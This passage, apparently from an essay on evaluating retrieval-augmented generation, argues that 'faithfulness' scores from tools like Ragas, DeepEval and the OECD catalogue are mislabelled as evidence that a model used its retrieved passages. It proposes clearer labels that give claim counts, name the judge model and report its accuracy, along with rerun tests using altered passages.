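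LatticeFlow's *RAG Faithfulness* treats low faithfulness alone as a signal that "the model is not using the context it was given". In one of its examples, the reference gives ABB's 2023 return on equity as 28.6%, and the model answers 21.4%. The model may have drawn that number from its training data, but it may also have used the document and copied the figure for the wrong year.

DeepEval attributes a combination of high relevancy and low faithfulness to the model "leaning on parametric knowledge instead of retrieved evidence". This diagnosis is odd under DeepEval's default rule, because unsupported additions do not lower the score. A low score means that many claims contradict the retrieved passages, which could also happen if the model misread the passages.

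LatticeFlow gives a claim its highest score, 1.0, when a retrieved reference supports it, and also concludes from that score that "the model is grounding its output in the provided context". This inference is the less reliable of the two, for the same reason as in the Berlin example. LatticeFlow's own example is Microsoft's 2023 return on equity, a published figure that a model could have learned in training.

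### The OECD's catalogue entry

The clearest case of treating the two properties as one is the entry for faithfulness in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD)'s *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. In January 2026, the entry began by defining faithfulness as factual consistency with the provided context. It then gave the Ragas formula and mentioned the same optional checker that Ragas describes.

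The next part of the entry, on the metric's relevance to trustworthy AI, describes faithfulness to reasoning instead. According to the entry, faithfulness measures whether explanations accurately reflect "the true factors behind model outputs", as opposed to "plausible but misleading narratives". Jacovi and Goldberg drew the same contrast with plausibility. The entry also lists several suitable tests, such as changing the input and checking whether the explanation predicts the effect, but the Ragas formula includes none of them.

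In Mayne and colleagues' heart disease example, the patient's profile supports the explanation's only claim, so the formula would give 1 ÷ 1, a perfect score. An auditor who relied on the entry would conclude that the explanation accurately reflected why the model reached its diagnosis, even though the explanation left out the patient's age.

The OECD adds a disclaimer that the tools and metrics are solely those of their original authors and are "not vetted or endorsed" by the organization. This is fair warning about the quality of the metrics, but it doesn't correct the description. Ragas's documentation doesn't mention the factors behind a model's output, so the mistake seems to have originated in the catalogue. The disclaimer could even lead readers to blame Ragas for it.

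### How people read the scores

Whoever wrote the catalogue entry had the formula at hand, so the entry is some evidence that people can confuse the two properties. Bal and Puhan's conclusion about their prompt is a milder example. They understood the metric well enough to explain the result they got without passages, but still read more into the other scores than the rule allows.

Some of the intended readers are compliance checkers, who may know less about the metrics than researchers do. IBM advertises that its metrics help "ensure compliance with regulatory requirements". DeepEvalEx recommends its metric for compliance checks "where outputs must be traceable to sources", although the metric counts a claim as faithful even if it appears in no source. An answer with no traceable claims could therefore pass such a check with a perfect score.

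Dashboards can make it easier to confuse the two properties. Databricks lets programmers request the Ragas scorer by the name "Faithfulness" alone, so a score can appear in a report without its definition. DeepEval and Microsoft also attach the judge's written reason for each score, which someone skimming a dashboard could mistake for the model's reason for its answer.

Product documentation can show what vendors tell their customers, but not what customers or auditors conclude from it, whether a misreading has harmed anyone, or whether a regulator would accept a citation as an explanation of a model's answer. A fairly cheap experiment could test what auditors conclude. Researchers could show two groups of auditors the same answers and scores, with the label "faithfulness: 0.95" for one group and "the passages support 95% of the claims" for the other. They could then ask both groups how likely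 it is that the model took each answer from its passages. If the first group gave much higher estimates for answers like "Berlin", the label would be misleading them.

### What an accurate label would state

A label needs to name the source, the method and the judge, and to make clear that nobody tested causal use. For the Einstein answer, it could read:

> The retrieved passage supports 2 of the answer's 5 claims, contradicts 1 and does not mention the other 2. GPT-4o-mini identified and judged the claims. Nobody tested whether the model that wrote the answer used the passage.

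The three counts are more useful than a single ratio because a reader can calculate both 0.4 and 0.8 from them. They would also have exposed the result without passages, because the count of supported claims would have been zero. For IBM's default method, an accurate label would be "71% of the words in the answer also appear in the retrieved passages", which few people would mistake for an account of the model's reasoning.

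The label could also include the judge's accuracy, since even the best checkers make many mistakes. Langfuse recommends that a person label 20 to 50 answers and compare the results with the judge's. This is a sensible minimum, but it gives only a rough estimate. If the judge agreed with the person on 80% of the answers, the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points with 20 answers and about 11 with 50.

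A company that wants to know whether its model uses the passages could rerun a sample of its traffic with altered passages, as Abbas and colleagues did. Langfuse suggests that scoring 5% to 10% of live answers is usually enough to track trends in source faithfulness, and a smaller share might be enough for the reruns. The company could then report the result separately: "The answer followed the altered passage in 87 of 100 reruns."
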